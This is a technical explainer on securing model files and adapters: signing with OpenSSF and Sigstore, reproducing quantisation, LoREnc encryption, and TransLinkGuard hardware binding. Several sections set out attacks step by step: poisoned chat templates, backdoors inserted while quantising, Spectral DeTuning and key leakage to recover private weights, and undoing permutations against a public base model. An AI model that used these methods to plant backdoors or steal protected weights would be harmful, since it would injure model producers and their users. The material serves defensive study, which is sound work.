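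Fixing the revision means always downloading one saved version of a repository instead of the latest. This closes the timing gap in Diffusers because both requests then fetch the same version. If a company had fixed Mir2k's first model at its original revision, it would never have received the poisoned template, but it would have kept distributing a file that contained the Windows program.

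## The OpenSSF standard for signing models

Pinning a model to one revision keeps out later changes, but it does not show who made the files or whether someone altered them before the first download. After intruders got into part of Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that public models had been altered. Signatures from the models' publishers would have let users check this themselves.

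The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a standard for such signatures, called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that works for models of any type and size, so a producer can sign a small adapter as well as a complete model.

### Signing and checking a folder

The producer's signing tool works on a whole folder:

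1. It computes a hash of every file, usually with the hash function SHA-256.
2. It writes the name and hash of each file into a list called a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with the producer's private key.

The tool saves one separate file containing the manifest, the signature and the information needed to check them. It does not change the model's files.

Suppose version 2 of an adapter has this manifest, with made-up hashes cut to four characters:

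| File | Hash |
|---|---|
| adapter_model.safetensors | 7c1e |
| adapter_config.json | b204 |

A user's tool first checks that the expected producer signed the manifest. It then hashes the files on disk and compares the results with the hashes in the manifest. The user has to specify the expected producer, because anyone can alter an adapter and sign the result with their own key.

| What an attacker does to version 2 | What the tool finds | Result |
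|---|---|---|
| Changes one byte of the weights | The weights no longer hash to 7c1e | Rejected |
| Doubles α in the configuration | The configuration no longer hashes to b204 | Rejected |
| Adds a Python file | The manifest does not list this file | Rejected |
| Combines the weights with version 1's configuration | The configuration does not hash to b204 | Rejected |
| Alters the files and signs a new manifest | The signer is not the expected producer | Rejected |
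| Replaces the whole folder and its signature with version 1 | Everything matches | Accepted |
| Deletes the signature | There is nothing to check | Depends on the node's settings |

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) includes a similar test. After someone deletes the configuration file from a signed IBM model, the tool reports a signature mismatch.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends one signature over the entire collection of files, because separate signatures would not stop an attacker from combining genuine files from different versions. For an adapter, this could pair the weights with the wrong α.

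Some producers sign only the weights, which leaves the chat template and configuration open to changes. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that exploits this, and reports that signing the whole release would prevent it but that publishers on open model hubs rarely do so.

The tool does not always detect an added file. By default it ignores files that belong to Git, the version-control system that Hugging Face repositories use. The signing format also lets a user check only the files they need, for example when a repository offers the same weights in several file formats. Checking only some files is safe as long as the node loads nothing else from the folder.

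### Old versions and missing signatures

Because version 1's signature stays valid indefinitely, an attacker who controls a server could get a node to reinstall version 1 without any warning, even if it has a known flaw. Kliukovkin (2026) points out in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* that the attacker could also substitute a completely different model signed by the same producer.

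Kliukovkin proposes two remedies for KServe, an open-source platform for running models on groups of servers. The operator can specify the model's name and version as well as its signer. This requires a version number in the signed data, but OMS did not yet support such custom fields in June 2025. Alternatively, the operator can store the hash of the manifest that the node should accept. The node then rejects every other version, so the operator has to update the hash with each release.

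Attackers can also delete a signature, so a node has to reject unsigned files. It should also refuse to start if the checking tool crashes or cannot reach the information it needs. This lets an attacker easily keep a service offline, which Kliukovkin considers an acceptable tradeoff. A node that only displays a warning would still run the attacker's file.

Speed is not a good reason to skip the check. Kliukovkin found that hashing a 140 GB file during the download added less than 0.1% to the delivery time. Hashing it afterwards added 53%, because the computer had to read the whole file from disk again. For a 10 MB adapter, either method takes negligible time.

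A check at download does not detect later changes on the node. CoSAI recommends repeating the check immediately before the node loads the model into memory.

### Key pairs and Sigstore

An ordinary key pair is simple and works without an internet connection, which suits drones and isolated servers. But a thief who copies the private key can sign altered adapters until users stop trusting that key, and the producer may never discover the theft.

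Sigstore, another OpenSSF project, replaces the long-lived key with a login:

1. The producer logs in with an account from a provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft.
2. Sigstore issues a certificate that links the account to a new public key. As Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains, the certificate is valid only long enough to sign one model.
3. The tool signs the manifest and records the signature in a public log. People can add entries to this log but cannot remove or change them.
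4. The user specifies the account and login provider they expect. Their tool checks the certificate and a proof that the signature is in the log.

The log entry shows that the producer signed while the certificate was valid, so users can still check the signature after the certificate expires.

| | Key pair | Sigstore |
|---|---|---|
| What the user has to know | The right public key | The right account and login provider |
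| What an attacker has to steal | The private key | Access to the account |
| Public record of signatures | None | Every signature |

Users can mistake an attacker's account for the producer's. An attacker can register an email address that resembles the producer's and use it to sign an altered adapter. The signature and log entry would both be valid, so a user who copied the address from the attacker's page would notice nothing wrong.

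The log also does not stop an attacker who has taken over the producer's real account. The producer can use it to discover the unexpected signature and warn users, but only if someone is monitoring it. PyPI's *Model Transparency*, the documentation for a version of the signing tool, advises producers to check the log for signatures made under their own identity.

Short-lived certificates should limit the damage from a stolen login, but only if Sigstore's software works correctly. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* describes a flaw that turned a single stolen login token into permanent signing access.

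A company may not want the public log to show competitors when it releases private adapters. It can run its own copy of Sigstore or use ordinary keys instead. Kliukovkin also recommends keys or certificates for servers without internet access, since checking a Sigstore signature requires a connection to Sigstore's public services.

### Who signs, and who checks

OpenSSF released version 1.0 of its signing tool on 4 April 2025. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) wrote in the announcement, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, that nothing on Kaggle or Hugging Face showed whether an uploaded model was the one its developers had meant to release.

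NVIDIA had started slightly earlier. Since March 2025, it has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. It signs each model just before publication, so the signature on a model from another developer, such as Meta's Llama 3.1, shows that NVIDIA published the files, not that Meta made them.

NVIDIA instructs users to download the model, its signature and the certificate for checking the signature from the same service. An intruder who controlled that service could replace all three. A user who had saved the certificate earlier, or obtained it some other way, would notice the change.

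Google's model hub Kaggle has prototyped automatic model signing. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes how the hub signs each model with the uploader's identity during upload, then displays it as signed. Because publishers don't have to do anything, this would probably lead to far more signatures than asking them to install a tool.

Kaggle signs whatever it receives, including an adapter that someone altered before the upload. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) notes the same problem with software registries that sign uploads, where a release from an attacker with a stolen token gets the same signature as a genuine one. CoSAI recommends signing as soon as training ends and again at publication.

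On Hugging Face, signing still seems to be up to individual publishers. IBM's *Signature verification* explains how to check its Granite models but calls signing experimental. There appears to be no published count of models on the site that have an OMS signature.

The closest measurement is from 2023, before OMS existed, and covers signatures on individual changes to repositories. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found that publishers had signed about 1,240 of 2.02 million changes on Hugging Face, and that only 296 of those signatures were valid. The researchers could not find out why the others failed, because Hugging Face does not publish the keys.

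Maven Central, a registry for Java software, requires signatures, and its publishers signed 97.1% of their files in the same year. Docker Hub offered a dedicated signing tool but did not require its use. Only 1% of its releases were signed, although all of those signatures were valid. Major security incidents had little visible effect on signing rates. If model hubs follow the same pattern, better tools will reduce mistakes, but most publishers will sign only if a hub requires it or does it for them.

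There is even less evidence about verification, and nobody seems to have measured how many users verify model signatures. Kliukovkin wrote in July 2026 that signatures still had to be verified manually when a service downloads a model, and that the proposal to build verification into KServe was still under review. An add-on distributed by Red Hat can verify signatures automatically, but only for services that an operator has marked.

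*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a more general gate that would check signed claims about every model and adapter before it enters a company's systems. The paper includes a plan for testing the gate but no results.

### Signed but harmful

A publisher can validly sign an adapter that it has backdoored itself, so users still need the detection methods that Lelle and others are developing. The account that added malicious chat templates to its own models on Hugging Face could have signed the models again after the change.

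Signing makes it harder for a publisher to deny having released a file. CoSAI argues that users can stop trusting a producer who makes false claims. The risk of losing that trust gives an established company a reason to be careful, but it will not deter someone who creates an account for a single attack.

A producer can also sign claims about a model, such as what data it was trained on or how it scored on a test. The signature shows who made the claim and that nobody has changed it, but it doesn't prove that the claim is true. The user can only test the model or trust the producer.

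### Merged and quantised files

When someone merges an adapter into a base model, neither original signature applies to the merged model. CoSAI therefore expects whoever makes a derived model to sign it.

Quantising, which stores each weight in fewer bits, has the same effect. Volunteers often quantise models when they make GGUF files. A volunteer can sign the new file, but that signature shows only who made the file. A dishonest volunteer could insert a backdoor while quantising and then sign the result.

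Other people could expose this by quantising the signed original themselves and comparing hashes. The check works only if repeating the quantisation honestly produces an identical file, and often it does not. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, traced much of the difference to how processors round numbers.

Suppose a computer keeps two significant digits and has to calculate 1.2 × 1.2 + 0.32. If it rounds after each step, it gets 1.4 + 0.32 = 1.72, which rounds to 1.7. If it does both steps at once and rounds only at the end, it gets 1.44 + 0.32 = 1.76, which rounds to 1.8. Quantising software divides weights into blocks and searches for the best scale for each one. A tiny rounding difference can make it choose a different scale, which changes the stored weights.

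Liu and Tsai looked at the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026 and found 198 with suitable files. None of the 198 recorded all the information needed to repeat the quantisation, including the compiler and processor type. GGUF has no standard field for these details.

Many of the files can still be reproduced. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories. The published information was enough for only one, but once they worked out the compiler's rounding setting and each tensor's precision, they reproduced seven exactly on an x86 processor, the kind in most PCs. The rate may be lower elsewhere, because all four repositories came from one publisher who shared unusually useful information.

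In Liu and Tsai's main comparison, changing one compiler setting made the tested processors produce matching results. The change had no measurable effect on quality in the one model they tested, with a perplexity of 10.750 instead of 10.744. Publishers would also have to share the calibration data that some quantisation methods use to identify the most important weights. When Liu and Tsai recalculated these data from the same text, they got slightly different values, which changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors.

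Even an exact match doesn't prove that a quantised model is safe. An attacker can design full-precision weights that seem harmless but become harmful when quantised, so anyone who honestly repeats the quantisation would reproduce the harmful file.

A company can avoid most of this by downloading the signed base model and adapter, checking both, and merging and quantising them itself. It can then sign the result with its own key before sending it to its nodes. This is less practical for someone who downloads a quantised model because their computer cannot handle the original.

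### Which base model?

A node that keeps the adapter separate computes Wx + BAx. The producer's signature covers the adapter matrices B and A but not the base model's weights W. If an attacker replaces the base model, the adapter still passes the signature check, although the node's answers now come from a different model.

The adapter's configuration usually names a base model, and the signature protects that name. But the repository's owner can change the weights without changing the name, so the node also has to check the base model's own signature or hash.

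A producer could put the base model's hash in an extra file in the adapter's folder. OMS would cover this file like any other, but the software that loads the adapter would have to read the hash and check it against the base model's hash. CoSAI calls this kind of link signature chaining and describes it as the stage after basic signing.

Many publishers do not name the base model in a form that software can easily find. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face and found that only 29.6% had a tag for the base model. Some of the others have no base model because their developers trained them from scratch, so the share of adapters without a tag is unknown.

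### The IETF draft

A proposal submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, would link the stages of a model's life. Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, describes five kinds of signed record:

| Record | Main contents |
|---|---|
| Training data | One hash that covers every training document |
| Weights | A hash of the weights |
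| Quantisation | Hashes of the original weights, the quantised file and the software, plus the error in each layer |
| Deployment | A hash of the weights in use and the public key for checking the service's answers |
| Answer | Hashes of the prompt and the answer, plus the time |

Each record after the first refers to the one before it. A customer could trace a signed answer to the deployment that produced it, then follow the references back to the weights and training data. If someone altered the record for the weights, its hash would no longer match the reference in the next record.

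The chain would make it harder for a service to secretly replace a model with a cheaper one. However, the service signs its own answers, so a dishonest operator could run one model and sign its answers as if they came from another. The deployment record can include a TEE's statement of what the hardware is running, which would make this harder. Sharif also acknowledges that an attacker who stole a provider's main key could forge the whole chain.

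The quantisation record lets a user reject a file if the error in some layer is unusually large, but Liu and Tsai found that a small, targeted change can keep the error below such a limit. The record also need not include the calibration data, and a hash of the quantising software is not enough for someone on another type of computer to repeat the quantisation.

For adapters, the main gap is that the March 2026 version has no separate record for fine-tuning. Its record for weights refers to training data but has no field for a base model, so it could identify an adapter's weights without specifying the model they modify.

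The proposal is an individual draft by Raza Sharif of CyberSecAI, not an IETF standard. Such drafts are valid for at most six months, and the IETF asks people to cite them only as work in progress. The March version expired on 2 October 2026.

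## LoREnc: encrypting a base model and its adapters on a phone

A signature lets a phone check who made an adapter, but it does not stop the phone's owner from copying the file. Ordinary encryption doesn't fully prevent copying, because the decrypted weights sit in memory while the model runs. A TEE could hide those weights, but *NNSplitter* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2023) puts the secure memory available to trusted applications at around 10 MB, far too little for a model of several gigabytes.

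In weight-space encryption, the producer alters a model's weights so that the model still runs on the phone's ordinary processor but gives useless output, and keeps the information that reverses the change as a key. LoREnc, which Ahn and colleagues at Samsung published in May 2026, encrypts a base model and its adapters together in this way, without retraining or training data. Encrypting the base model makes sense only if it is private, such as one that a phone maker developed for its own devices, because anyone can download a public one.

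### Singular value decomposition

LoREnc relies on singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits a matrix into simple components and ranks them by strength:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σₙuₙvₙᵀ.

Each u is a column of numbers and each vᵀ is a row, so each product uvᵀ is a matrix of rank 1. The columns u all have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, and the same is true of the rows vᵀ. The numbers σ, called singular values, are never negative and run from largest to smallest. For an input x, each component takes the part of x that lies along v, multiplies it by σ, and outputs the result along u.

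Let W = diag(10, 1), the matrix with 10 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. It is the sum of two components, diag(10, 0) and diag(0, 1), with singular values of 10 and 1. W maps the input (1, 1) to (10, 1). Removing the component with singular value 10 changes the output to (0, 1).

LoREnc removes the strongest components because this changes the weights the most. The Frobenius norm of the change is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values removed, and the Samsung team proves that no other choice of the same number of components gives a larger norm. The proof does not show how hard the change is to reverse.

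### How LoREnc locks the files

The producer chooses how many components to remove from each protected matrix. This number is Δr, and the team used 4 for the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. The producer then does the following:

1. Add up the Δr strongest components of W to get L, and give the phone the truncated base model W̃ = W − L.
2. Add L to the adapter to get C = L + BA. This raises the rank from r to r + Δr.
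3. Apply SVD to C. The Δr strongest components become the restoration key, K, and the remaining r components become the locked adapter, E.
4. Split E into two thin matrices, B′ and A′, choose a random orthogonal matrix M (a rotation or reflection, whose inverse is Mᵀ), and store the equivalent pair B′M and MᵀA′ instead.

With the key, the phone gets

W̃ + K + E = (W − L) + (L + BA) = W + BA,

which is the original fine-tuned model. Without the key it has only W̃ + E. Here are the steps for W = diag(10, 1), an adapter with BA = diag(0, 2), and one removed component:

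| Matrix | Value |
|---|---|
| Removed component, L | diag(10, 0) |
| Base model on the phone, W̃ | diag(0, 1) |
| Adapter plus removed component, C | diag(10, 2) |
| Restoration key, K | diag(10, 0) |
| Locked adapter, E | diag(0, 2) |
| Model without the key, W̃ + E | diag(0, 3) |
| Model with the key, W̃ + K + E | diag(10, 3) |

The key consists of two thin matrices for every protected matrix in the model. For Stable Diffusion with Δr = 4, that is about 1.7 million numbers, or 3.4 MB at 16 bits each, while an ordinary encryption key is usually a few dozen bytes. Each adapter has its own key.

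The rotation in step 4 hides a pattern that SVD leaves in the stored matrices, whose columns and rows would otherwise be perpendicular and sorted by strength. The rotation doesn't change the product of the two matrices, E, so anyone can multiply them and apply SVD to recover the pattern.

### Output with and without the key

The Samsung team tested LoREnc on Stable Diffusion with five adapters, using 100 captions as prompts. They measured how well each image matched its caption with CLIP, a separate model that compares images with text. These are the average scores:

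| | Base model alone | With an adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.267 | 0.260–0.271 |
| LoREnc without the key | 0.118 | 0.116–0.121 |
| LoREnc with the key | 0.118 | 0.260–0.271 |

Without the key, the images lost their structure and no longer matched their captions. All five adapters' averages matched the originals to three decimal places when the key was used. The base model alone stayed locked in both cases because the phone applies the key only with an adapter.

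The team also tested two language models, GPT-2 and the eight-billion-weight version of Llama 3. Both performed as before with the key, but their perplexity rose without it.

Refael, Hakim and colleagues (2024) had already found in *SLIP* that language models can depend heavily on a few components. They removed components from one matrix at a time in Llama-2-7B and two smaller models. For some kinds of matrix, removing fewer than ten components raised perplexity from around 10 to the thousands.

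The number of components to remove depends on the model. When the Samsung team removed four from each of 112 matrices in Sana-0.6B, a newer and very compact image generator, dogs and airplanes were still recognisable. Removing 16 from each left little more than colours. A producer therefore has to test each model before release, because a setting that worked on another model may not be enough.

### Overhead and retraining

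A thief without the key can try to repair the locked model by training it further. The Samsung team tested this with different numbers of image-caption pairs, making one pass through each set. The table shows the results for 100,000 pairs and the overhead of each setting. The last column shows the share of the lost CLIP score that retraining recovered.

| Components removed | Extra parameters | Extra computation | Extra time on a phone | Score when locked | Score after retraining | Loss recovered |
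|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 0.10% | 0.2% | 0.125 | 0.249 | 87% |
| 4 | 0.19% | 0.40% | 0.2% | 0.118 | 0.231 | 76% |
| 16 | 0.78% | 1.60% | 19% | 0.127 | 0.220 | 66% |
| 64 | 3.11% | 6.41% | 28% | 0.132 | 0.187 | 41% |

At the team's recommended setting of four components, retraining recovered about three quarters of the lost score, which is hard to reconcile with their description of the retrained model as still far below the original. Even 10,000 pairs raised the score to 0.211, recovering more than 60% of the loss. The team used 32 pairs per training step, so one pass through 100,000 pairs takes only 3,125 steps, and a thief could train for longer.

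CLIP scores are a limited measure of theft because they only measure whether an image matches its caption. A retrained model could score well and still produce uglier images than the original, and it might have relearned ordinary image-making from the new data without recovering what made the private model special. With only 100 pairs, the score barely rose, from 0.118 to 0.137, so LoREnc holds off a thief who has almost no data.

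Removing more components makes retraining less effective, but the claim of less than 1% overhead then no longer holds. At 16 components, running time increases much more than computation does, which the team attributes to memory access and to how the phone's software handles matrices of certain sizes. They ran only the middle part of Stable Diffusion's main network on the phone, a Galaxy Fold 4, because of its limited memory. They also used a standard benchmark app, so the times probably don't include moving data in and out of a TEE, which a phone would have to do if the TEE applied the key.

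### Comparison with NNSplitter

The Samsung team compared LoREnc's resistance to retraining with that of NNSplitter, which damages a model by altering a few hundred weights. A TEE stores the positions of these weights and the information needed to restore them. To save space, NNSplitter alters only weights whose original values were close to one constant, so the TEE can store that constant once instead of a value for each weight.

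NNSplitter has to choose carefully which weights to alter, so it uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by a score, to find the parts of the network where changes do the most damage. On ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11 million weights, Zhou and colleagues altered 275 weights and reduced accuracy from 93% to 10%, no better than guessing. Altering 275 weights at random reduced it only to about 91%.

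LoREnc is easier to apply than NNSplitter because it needs only matrix calculations. To use NNSplitter on Stable Diffusion, the Samsung team had to train the altered weights on a large set of captioned images, which produced 2,295 secret weights. LoREnc's key for the same model has over 700 times as many numbers. Withholding that much more information should make LoREnc harder to reverse, so comparing how well the two methods resist retraining isn't like for like.

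NNSplitter is also a weak baseline against a thief who has a related public model. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, a different team from NNSplitter's, attacked protected models that a company had fine-tuned from public ones. Their attack looks for weights that differ unusually from the public version, replaces them with the public values, and retrains the model on at most 1% of the task data. Across ten combinations of model and task, the average accuracies were:

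| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unprotected | 91.1% |
| Protected by NNSplitter, after the attack | 90.5% |
| Public model retrained on the same small dataset | 62.5% |

The attack also defeated LoRO, a scheme that hides weights by adding a low-rank matrix. A low-rank change alters the weights in only a few directions and leaves the others exposed. LoREnc also makes a low-rank change when it removes L, but the 2026 study did not test LoREnc. The study's method for removing low-rank changes needs at least four copies of the same weights, each changed differently, and LoREnc puts only one truncated copy on the phone.

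### Spectral DeTuning

Some attacks recover a private base model from its fine-tuned versions. Suppose a company keeps its base model W secret but releases several models, each made by merging a different LoRA adapter into W. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024) showed that someone with enough of these models can often calculate W almost exactly, using a method called Spectral DeTuning.

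Each released model has the weights W′ᵢ = W + Mᵢ, where Mᵢ is an adapter's low-rank change. The attack looks for one matrix W and a set of low-rank matrices Mᵢ that together explain all the released weights:

1. Average the released matrices W′ᵢ to get a first guess at W.
2. Subtract the guess from each W′ᵢ, apply SVD to the difference, and keep only its r strongest components as the guess for Mᵢ.
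3. Subtract each Mᵢ from its W′ᵢ and average the results to get a better guess at W.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guesses settle.

The method needs no training data and never runs the model. It works better if the attacker starts with a low rank in step 2 and raises it whenever progress stalls. The attacker doesn't need to know the real rank in advance, because they can find it from the differences between the released models.

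Too few versions leave the answer ambiguous. For example, diag(10, 3) and diag(13, 1) could come from the base diag(10, 1) with the rank-1 changes diag(0, 2) and diag(3, 0), or from the base diag(13, 3) with the rank-1 changes diag(−3, 0) and diag(0, −2). More versions rule out such alternatives.

Horwitz and colleagues measured the error by taking the base-10 logarithm of the mean squared difference from the true weights in each layer, then averaging over the layers. Lower numbers are better:

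| Base model | Versions used | One fine-tuned version | Average of the versions | Spectral DeTuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 5 | −6.9 | −7.5 | −17.8 |
| Mistral-7B, tuned on conversations | 12 | −8.7 | −9.3 | −16.5 |
| Mistral-7B, then tuned on human preferences | 8 | −9.9 | −10.8 | −22.1 |

A score of −17.8 corresponds to an error of roughly one billionth in a typical weight. The Stable Diffusion adapters came from a public website, so the attack also works on adapters that weren't made for the experiment. Recovering Mistral-7B took less than five minutes on a cluster of desktop graphics cards. Horwitz and colleagues knew of no defence at the time.

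The Samsung team ran the attack on Stable Diffusion with the original settings and reports that LoREnc protected the base model, as the equations suggest it would. The attack finds what all the versions have in common. Without the keys, that is the truncated matrix W̃, which the thief already has on the phone. None of the locked versions contains the missing part, L.

### What the locked files reveal

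The Samsung team claims practical resistance to model recovery, not cryptographic secrecy. A file encrypted with a good cipher reveals practically nothing about the original except its length, whereas LoREnc leaves most of W readable and withholds a few components. Several possible attacks follow from LoREnc's equations, but the paper's supplement tests none of them, so it is unknown how well they would work on a real model.

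**Using a locked adapter with the original base model.** In the earlier example, the locked adapter E is diag(0, 2), the same as the original adapter. Someone who has W can add E to it and get the fine-tuned model, diag(10, 3), without the key. This happens whenever the adapter's changes are weaker than the removed components and perpendicular to them.

If the adapter overlaps with the removed components, the thief gets only part of it. With BA = diag(3, 2), the key is diag(13, 0) and the locked adapter is again diag(0, 2), so the thief gets diag(10, 3) instead of diag(13, 3).

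Real adapters may often be close to the first case. In the original LoRA experiments, the four strongest components of one GPT-3 matrix had a combined Frobenius norm of 21.67, while the change made by a rank-4 adapter had a norm of 6.91. The adapter mainly strengthened directions that were weak in the base model. If this is typical, LoREnc gives little protection to a private adapter for a public base model such as Stable Diffusion or Llama 3. It would also fail to protect a private base model's adapters once that model leaked.

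A thief can work out the directions of the missing components from the truncated matrix. In the example, W̃ = diag(0, 1) gives zero output for the input (1, 0), so the removed component must have acted on that input. Its output must also have been perpendicular to the remaining component's output. The thief therefore knows everything about the removed component except its strength, which was 10, and possibly its sign.

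The same reasoning applies to any square matrix whose singular values are all above zero. Applying SVD to W̃ gives Δr singular values of zero, and their directions cover exactly the inputs and outputs that L acted on. If Δr = 4, a thief is missing only the mapping from four input directions to four output directions, which takes 16 numbers, compared with 32,768 in the key for a 4096 by 4096 matrix. The thief could freeze everything else and train only those 16 numbers for each matrix, which might need much less data than the Samsung team's retraining attack.

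This would be harder if the phone stores each weight in only a few bits, because rounding could turn the zeros into small nonzero values. Matrices that are not square also leave more numbers unknown. But Refael and colleagues show that the general concern is justified. Their system splits matrices in the same way, and an attacker can recover the hidden part with a few queries if that part consists of only the strongest component.

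**Reusing a key.** In the example, every adapter of the form diag(0, b) with b between 0 and 10 has the same key, so a customer who buys one adapter and manages to read its key could unlock the others. The customer could also recover the private base model by adding the key to the truncated one: diag(0, 1) + diag(10, 0) = diag(10, 1). With real adapters, the keys would differ slightly, so the results would be approximate.

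If a customer with several adapters can read the keys, they could restore each fine-tuned model exactly and get W + BA for each adapter. Spectral DeTuning needs these merged weights, and five versions were enough for Stable Diffusion. LoREnc's resistance to that attack therefore depends on customers being unable to read the keys on their own phones, which even a TEE cannot guarantee.

Even a key that never leaves the TEE can leak through the results computed with it. If the TEE receives an input x from the ordinary processor and returns Kx, the phone's owner can record both. In the example, the input (1, 0) gives (10, 0) and the input (0, 1) gives (0, 0), which together reveal the whole key. For a larger matrix, the owner has to collect more input-output pairs and solve a set of linear equations.

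Refael and colleagues prevent this by having the trusted side hide the values that it exchanges with the ordinary processor. For each protected matrix:

1. The trusted side adds a list of random numbers, s, to the input x and sends x + s to the ordinary processor.
2. The ordinary processor returns W̃(x + s).
3. The trusted side subtracts W̃s, which it calculated in advance, to get W̃x.
4. It adds the result from the secret components and applies the network's next non-linear function.

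The calculations wrap around at a fixed number, as in secure aggregation, so x + s looks completely random to the ordinary processor. Refael and colleagues prove that the exchange reveals nothing more about the secret components than the model's answers do. They assume that the ordinary processor follows the protocol and that the exposed weights are safe to reveal. The follow-up paper *SLIP-SEC* (2025) develops the formal security argument further.

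LoREnc's published pseudocode covers only how the producer prepares the files and doesn't include this masking. Adding it would put a heavy load on a phone. Calculating W̃s takes as much work as the multiplication the TEE was supposed to avoid, although the phone could do it while idle. The TEE would also need access to the full truncated matrix. In the arrangement Refael and colleagues had in mind, the trusted side can be a cloud server with plenty of memory.

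## TransLinkGuard: tying a deployed model to secure hardware

LoREnc's key is safe only if secure hardware stores it and hides the calculations that use it. Running the whole model inside a TEE would achieve this, but most customers' devices can't do it. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, report that Arm TrustZone, the usual TEE on phones, has 16 to 64 MB of secure memory. A single matrix in Llama-3-8B takes 112 MB at 16 bits per weight.

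Such a TEE is also slow, because it can't use the device's graphics processor (GPU). *LoRO* (Xiong et al., 2025) reported that a TEE took 112 times as long to run language models. Designers therefore give the GPU the matrix multiplications, which account for most of the arithmetic, and leave the lighter steps to the TEE.

Some earlier systems kept a few complete layers inside the TEE and left the rest readable, so a thief could copy the readable layers and train replacements for the others. *TransLinkGuard* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) instead scrambles the weights of every layer, so that the model works only if the TEE takes part in each request.

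### How the permutation works

A permutation changes the order of a list but not its entries. A layer multiplies each input by a particular weight, so shuffling the weights pairs inputs with the wrong ones. Suppose a layer has the weights (2, 5, 1) and receives the input (3, 1, 4). Its output should be 2×3 + 5×1 + 1×4 = 15. The producer moves the last weight to the front and puts (1, 2, 5) on the device.

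| | Weights on the GPU | Input to the GPU | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | (2, 5, 1) | (3, 1, 4) | 15 |
| Locked model without the TEE | (1, 2, 5) | (3, 1, 4) | 25 |
| Locked model with the TEE | (1, 2, 5) | (4, 3, 1) | 15 |

The TEE knows the secret order and shuffles the input to match. A real layer has many rows of weights, and the producer shuffles them all in the same way. If P is the matrix that reorders the input, the locked weights are WPᵀ, and

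(WPᵀ)(Px) = W(PᵀP)x = Wx.

A device owner who saw both (3, 1, 4) and (4, 3, 1) could work out the shuffle order. The TEE therefore adds a random mask before it shuffles, as in Refael and colleagues' system. With the mask (10, 20, 30), the input becomes (13, 21, 34), which is shuffled to (34, 13, 21). The GPU then computes 1×34 + 2×13 + 5×21 = 165. The mask contributes 2×10 + 5×20 + 1×30 = 150 to this total, and the TEE subtracts that to get 15.

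TransLinkGuard does this once in each layer of a language model, just before the second matrix multiplication of the feed-forward part. The TEE removes the mask's contribution, then puts the result in the secret order that the next layer requires. Li and colleagues call this step authorisation. If someone copies the locked model to another device, that device can't perform the step, and the model's output is useless.

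### The original tests

Li and colleagues tested theft with five models and several tasks for each, 20 combinations in all. Their thief copied the locked weights and retrained them on less than 1% of the task's training data. For comparison, a second thief knew only the model's architecture and had the same data. No hardware can keep a thief below this second level, because a customer can always train an imitation on the model's answers. These are some of the accuracies that the thieves' models reached:

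| Model and task | Unprotected weights | TransLinkGuard | Architecture only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, school maths | 42.7% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Llama-2-7B, medical questions | 71.0% | 0% | 0% |
| RoBERTa, film reviews | 94.0% | 70.8% | 75.8% |
| GPT-2, textual inference | 81.0% | 47.8% | 35.2% |

A thief with the locked weights reached, on average, 1.01 times the accuracy of a thief with only the architecture. The ratio was 2.5 for unprotected weights and between 1.73 and 2.23 for four older split systems. However, the locked weights did help the thief with GPT-2 on textual inference.

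For legitimate users, whose model runs with the TEE, accuracy changed by at most 0.02 percentage points. The TEE added about 0.01% to the arithmetic for Llama-2-7B and 0.07% for RoBERTa, while the older systems did between 3% and 38% of the model's arithmetic inside the TEE.

These overhead figures count operations, and Li and colleagues did not measure running time. The figures also exclude the calculation of each mask's contribution, which Li and colleagues assumed the producer or the TEE would do in advance. That assumption later proved a serious weakness.

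### Recovering the order from a public base model

A list of 4,096 numbers has too many possible orders to guess, but a thief may be able to work out the right one by comparing the shuffled weights with the public base model. Wang, Dong and colleagues, in *Game of Arrows* (2025), pointed out that fine-tuning changes a base model's weights only slightly, and that shuffling changes their order but not their values. In the example above, if the base model had the weights (2.1, 4.9, 1.0), a thief could easily match them to the shuffled weights (1, 2, 5) and recover the original order.

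In a real model, a thief can make a far more reliable comparison by using whole columns of weights, each with hundreds of entries. Wang and colleagues measured the difference in direction between columns on a scale where 0 means the same direction and 1 means unrelated. On average, a fine-tuned column was 0.0006 from its counterpart in the base model and 0.80 from the next closest column.

They recovered at least 99.98% of the order in every model they analysed. After brief retraining on less than 1% of the task data, the copies taken from TransLinkGuard were on average 1.68 times as accurate as those of a thief without access to the weights, compared with 1.70 times for copies of an unprotected model. Li and colleagues had missed this weakness because the thief in their analysis never compared the locked weights with the public base model.

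The attack worked equally well on LoRA models. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned three base models at rank 16 and then protected the resulting weights. The figure was 1.70 with TransLinkGuard and 1.75 with no protection. Shuffling the weights therefore gives almost no protection to a producer who has merged an adapter into a public base model.

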